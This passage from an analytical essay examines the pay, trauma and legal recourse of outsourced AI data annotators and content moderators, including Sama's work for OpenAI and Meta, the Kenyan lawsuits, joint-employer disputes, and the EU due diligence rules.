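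These annotators worked for Sama, not OpenAI. The passages they read described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail, and one man had recurring visions of a scene he had labelled. All four said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama disputes much of their account:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
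| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

The number of passages matters because some were well over 1,000 words long. Someone who labelled 250 in a shift had about two minutes for each, while someone who labelled 70 had nearly eight.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the annotators took home. Sama points out that this also had to cover offices, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the difference wasn't all profit. Still, higher pay would have been a small expense for a company that investors were reportedly about to value at $29 billion. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Doubling take-home pay of $1.32 an hour would have added about $21,000 plus tax over those hours.

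OpenAI told Perrigo that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that annotators could refuse work without a penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. Nothing in the statement Perrigo quotes suggests that OpenAI had checked either point.

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama says OpenAI asked for illegal categories only after the work had started. OpenAI says there was a miscommunication, and that it never wanted such images and didn't open them.

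Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Most of the annotators moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Stopping was probably right, but the annotators shouldn't have lost income because of it. Paying the bonus to 36 people for the remaining eight months would have cost about $20,000. Neither company's contract seems to have required anyone to pay it.

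### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Sama's Nairobi office also moderated Facebook content for Meta. Moderators there have spent more than four years trying to establish that Meta shares responsibility for how Sama treated them.

Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, sued Sama and two Meta companies in May 2022. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that Motaung alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because it offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there.

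More than 180 moderators lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating for Facebook early that year, and they filed a second case. They say the companies dismissed them for trying to form a union (DW, *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators*, 2024). They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya called Meta the moderators' "true employer", in part because they worked in Facebook's own software. Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators, concludes in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that Facebook was therefore legally responsible for them. But Ongaya was making interim orders to apply until trial, including one for psychiatric care, so the question of who employed the moderators remains open.

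The two sides tried mediation that autumn, but it failed. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of stalling. Sama told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that it hoped talks would continue.

In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. The judges decided only that the labour court may hear the claims, though TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024) takes the ruling to mean that Meta can be held liable. The sum at stake is unclear. TechCabal and an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, both say the moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, but Nothias connects that figure with a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia.

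The moderators have strong medical evidence that they are ill. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that the head of mental health at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed more than 140 of them with conditions including severe post-traumatic stress disorder, and attributed these mainly to their work. He prepared his reports for the lawsuit and seems to have had no comparison group, so they are better evidence that the moderators are ill than that their work is the cause. The companies say they had professionals on site to look after moderators' mental health.

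The cases have still not reached a full hearing. The labour court postponed rulings due in February 2026. In April it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). O'Hanlon had sworn that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, which the moderators dispute. If they can show that it did, Meta will find it much harder to argue that it was only Sama's customer. The court does not appear to have set a trial date by early December.

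A newer case concerns annotation itself. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a suit against Meta and Sama by 30 people who say they labelled sexual and violent material, including video from Meta's smart glasses. One says that when he protested about the content, he was given a confidentiality agreement to sign. The plaintiffs want the court to declare the agreement void and award 3.6 billion shillings, reportedly 100 million each, although that would total only 3 billion for 30 people.

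Sama dismissed the man at the end of April. It had announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi that month after Meta ended its contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

### Whether Google is a joint employer of its raters

American labour law allows two companies to be joint employers of the same person. If Google is a joint employer of the people who rate its search results and AI answers, it has to bargain with their union even though a contractor such as GlobalLogic hires and pays them.

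The Alphabet Workers Union argues that Google has power over these jobs because it writes the rating guidelines, decides how much work there is and can end the contract. Google says that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employ the raters and are responsible for their working conditions. It repeated this in September 2025, after more than 200 of GlobalLogic's raters lost their jobs.

The National Labor Relations Board's test for joint employment favours Google. Under a 2020 rule, a company is a joint employer only if it has substantial direct and immediate control over matters such as pay, hiring, discipline or supervision. A client that writes detailed instructions but leaves discipline to the contractor might not qualify as one.

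No final ruling seems to have settled the question for raters. The closest precedent concerns people in Austin who worked on YouTube Music through another contractor, Cognizant, and voted 41 to 0 to unionise in 2023. The National Labor Relations Board treated Google as their joint employer and ruled in January 2024 that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain. Google's contract with Cognizant then expired, and a year later a federal appeals court threw out the board's order because there was no longer anything to bargain over. The court did not decide whether Google had been an employer.

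A client can therefore win this kind of dispute by waiting for the contract to end. A case in Barcelona may test whether workers can challenge the end of the contract itself. The contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the loss of its moderation contract with Meta, and a small union is suing both companies. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports the union's claim that the layoffs were retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package, which may make retaliation harder to prove.

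### Contract, control and benefit

The companies in these disputes mostly rely on the contract. By that standard, OpenAI owed Sama $12.50 an hour, Sama owed its staff their wages, and OpenAI owed the staff nothing. The standard is simple, and it lets a small company buy data without investigating every contractor's payroll. But the client decides how many contractors to put between itself and the annotators, so if contracts alone determine who owes what, it can avoid almost any duty to the annotators by adding another contractor.

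A better test is who controls the work. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, a statement by a labour-rights group, says that Meta's and Sama's responsibility should match "their actual control over the supply chain". This test can also sensibly divide responsibility between OpenAI and Sama. OpenAI chose the passages and the categories, and one annotator asked its researchers how to label a story in which consent was ambiguous. OpenAI should therefore answer for whether the annotators had fair warning of the content. Sama ran the payroll and the counselling, so it should answer for those, unless OpenAI's price made decent pay impossible, which seems unlikely at $12.50 an hour.

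Treating control as evidence of employment can discourage clients from looking after annotators. A client that follows the Partnership on AI's guidelines and deals with annotators' questions and complaints looks more like an employer than one that emails a spreadsheet and never asks how the work went. Courts could reduce this problem by considering what a client had the power to decide, whether or not it used that power. They could also refuse to count safety checks and complaint lines as evidence of employment.

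The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a broader approach in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), which uses clothing sweatshops as its main example. In a liability model, people answer for past harm that they caused. Young's "social connection" model adds a shared responsibility to change an unjust system in future. It falls on everyone whose ordinary actions help to keep the system going, even if they broke no rule and nobody can trace a particular injury to them.

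Young doesn't think everyone has to do the same amount. She suggests four considerations, which apply to annotation roughly like this:

- **Power:** OpenAI could change the price or the content of the contract, while someone who uses ChatGPT can do neither.
- **Privilege:** people who gain from the arrangement can usually afford to give something up to improve it.
- **Interest:** annotators have the most to gain from better conditions, so Young would give them a part in bringing about change too.
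- **Collective ability:** AI developers that already meet through the Partnership on AI could agree on a minimum price together, if competition law allowed it.

Young's idea of shared responsibility explains better than the other tests why a client should care how a vendor pays its workers before anything goes wrong. But it is a poor basis for a lawsuit, because even if OpenAI, Sama, investors and millions of users all share responsibility, a court can't tell how much each owes to the man with recurring visions. Young accepts this limit and reserves liability for people who cause specific harm.

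Martha Nussbaum raised another difficulty in her foreword to Young's posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argued that someone who ought to help fix a problem and keeps failing to will at some point deserve blame for the failure. That seems right, and it applies to clients. A laboratory that buys toxic-content labels now has read about the Kenyan workers, so it can't say that it didn't know what to look for, as a laboratory perhaps could have in 2021.

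### Human-rights due diligence

Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), a company should look for harm that it might cause or contribute to, or that is directly linked to its products through a supplier. It should then act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report publicly.

For an AI developer, that would mean finding out which vendors and subcontractors handle its data and talking to annotators without their managers present. If the developer contributed to a harm, for instance by setting an impossible deadline, it should help to put it right. If a supplier caused the harm alone, the developer should use its influence as a customer. The principles aren't legally binding.

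The EU made a version binding in 2024 with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, then narrowed it considerably before it took effect:

| | 2024 directive | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
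| Victims' claims for damages | An EU-wide right to sue | Left to national law |
| Fines | Maximum must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover | Capped at 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Companies must comply | In stages from 2027 | From July 2029 |

Google and Meta are easily large enough to be covered. Foreign companies face no employee threshold, so a foreign laboratory with a small staff and large European sales would also have to comply. A European developer like Mistral would be exempt because it has far fewer than 5,000 employees. Sama is presumably too small to be covered, but its largest clients would have to consider working conditions at Sama.

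The directive appears to cover annotation, because it includes suppliers whose work goes into developing a product or service. Covered companies must look most closely where serious harm is most likely, so an office where people label child abuse material should be a high priority. But the amendments discourage companies from sending questions to partners with fewer than 5,000 employees unless the information can't reasonably be obtained another way. Companies usually can't find out what annotators are paid without asking, so a serious client would still have grounds to ask.

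Losing the EU-wide right to sue probably matters most to annotators. A regulator in Dublin or Paris could fine a company for failing to oversee its vendors, but annotators in Nairobi wouldn't receive any of the money. An annotator who wanted damages would have to find a country whose ordinary law let her claim them and pay a lawyer there.

### What the laboratories publish

Due diligence includes reporting, and AI developers have published very little about the people who annotate their data. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was fairly open by the industry's standards. It stated that about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, had judged the model's answers. It also reported that those who responded to a survey generally thought their pay was fair, but not how much they were paid. A year later, Perrigo found that OpenAI did not disclose the names of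 its outsourcing companies.

Google's first technical report on Gemini (2023) said that everyone who did this work earned at least a local living wage. The commitment is clear and in line with DeepMind's internal rules, but the report gave no figures that an outsider could check. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) said the company works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts set standards for workers' wellbeing. The system card didn't describe those standards or name the platforms.

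Meta has said that its contractors must pay above the industry standard in their markets and provide trained support on site, according to *'They should care about us'*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor. In the same report, Sama says it paid moderators in Kenya four times the minimum wage. Even if both statements are true, the moderators could still have a good complaint, because pay above the standard of a badly paid industry can still be low.

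None of these statements includes an hourly rate by country or the findings of an outside audit. Laboratories may have decent reasons not to name a vendor, since a competitor could learn what data they are buying. Clothing companies also used to argue that they couldn't name their factories, until Nike published its list in 2005. A laboratory that still objected to naming vendors could publish its lowest hourly rate and number of annotators in each country, along with a summary of each audit.

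### Who can bind, inspect and penalise

The bodies that might set standards for annotation have very different powers:

| | Whom it can bind | What it can inspect | What it can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Authors who submit papers | What the authors disclose, plus complaints | Breaches of its code, by rejecting or withdrawing papers |
| Auditors | Companies that agree to take part | Public documents and workers' accounts, plus offices and files if the company cooperates | Poor conditions, with a low score or no badge |
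| Courts | Parties to a case within their jurisdiction | Documents and witnesses they can compel | Breaches of existing law, with damages and orders |
| Legislatures | Everyone their laws reach | Whatever they empower inspectors or regulators to demand | Breaches of the rules they write, usually with fines |
| Unions | Employers that sign an agreement | What members report, plus records the law or agreement lets them see | Broken agreements, through grievances, lawsuits and sometimes strikes |

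An annotator in Nairobi may want to know whether the price the client pays the vendor leaves room for better wages. A conference would never ask, and the vendor could refuse to tell an auditor. Perrigo found out by obtaining internal documents. A court could order the companies to produce the contract, but the Kenyan cases show that a worker may wait a long time before a witness has to answer questions.

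A court must also have jurisdiction over the client. Kenya's High Court accepted jurisdiction in the case about hate speech in Ethiopia because Facebook content reviewers had worked in Nairobi (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). A client that buys a batch of labels from a Kenyan vendor, but runs nothing like a review centre there, might be better able to contest jurisdiction.

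Unions can act faster where members work together, and a recent Kenyan ruling may help. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that the ruling lets outsourced workers join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. This could help a cleaner in a factory with a strong union, but it would do less for annotators in an office where neither the vendor nor the client has signed an agreement.

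Legislatures have the widest powers, but they can also use those powers to protect clients. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs, and Equidem accuses Meta of lobbying for laws that would shield it from future claims. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group that Mutemi directs, instead wants compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing companies.

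A legislature reluctant to make clients liable could start by requiring them to tell annotators who they are and what they pay the vendor per hour. A union would then know how much there was to bargain over, an auditor could compare the price with the payslips, and a court wouldn't have to spend years establishing whom the annotator could sue. Vendors would object that the figure exposes their margins, but OpenAI's contract with Sama suggests that annotators have good reason to see it.
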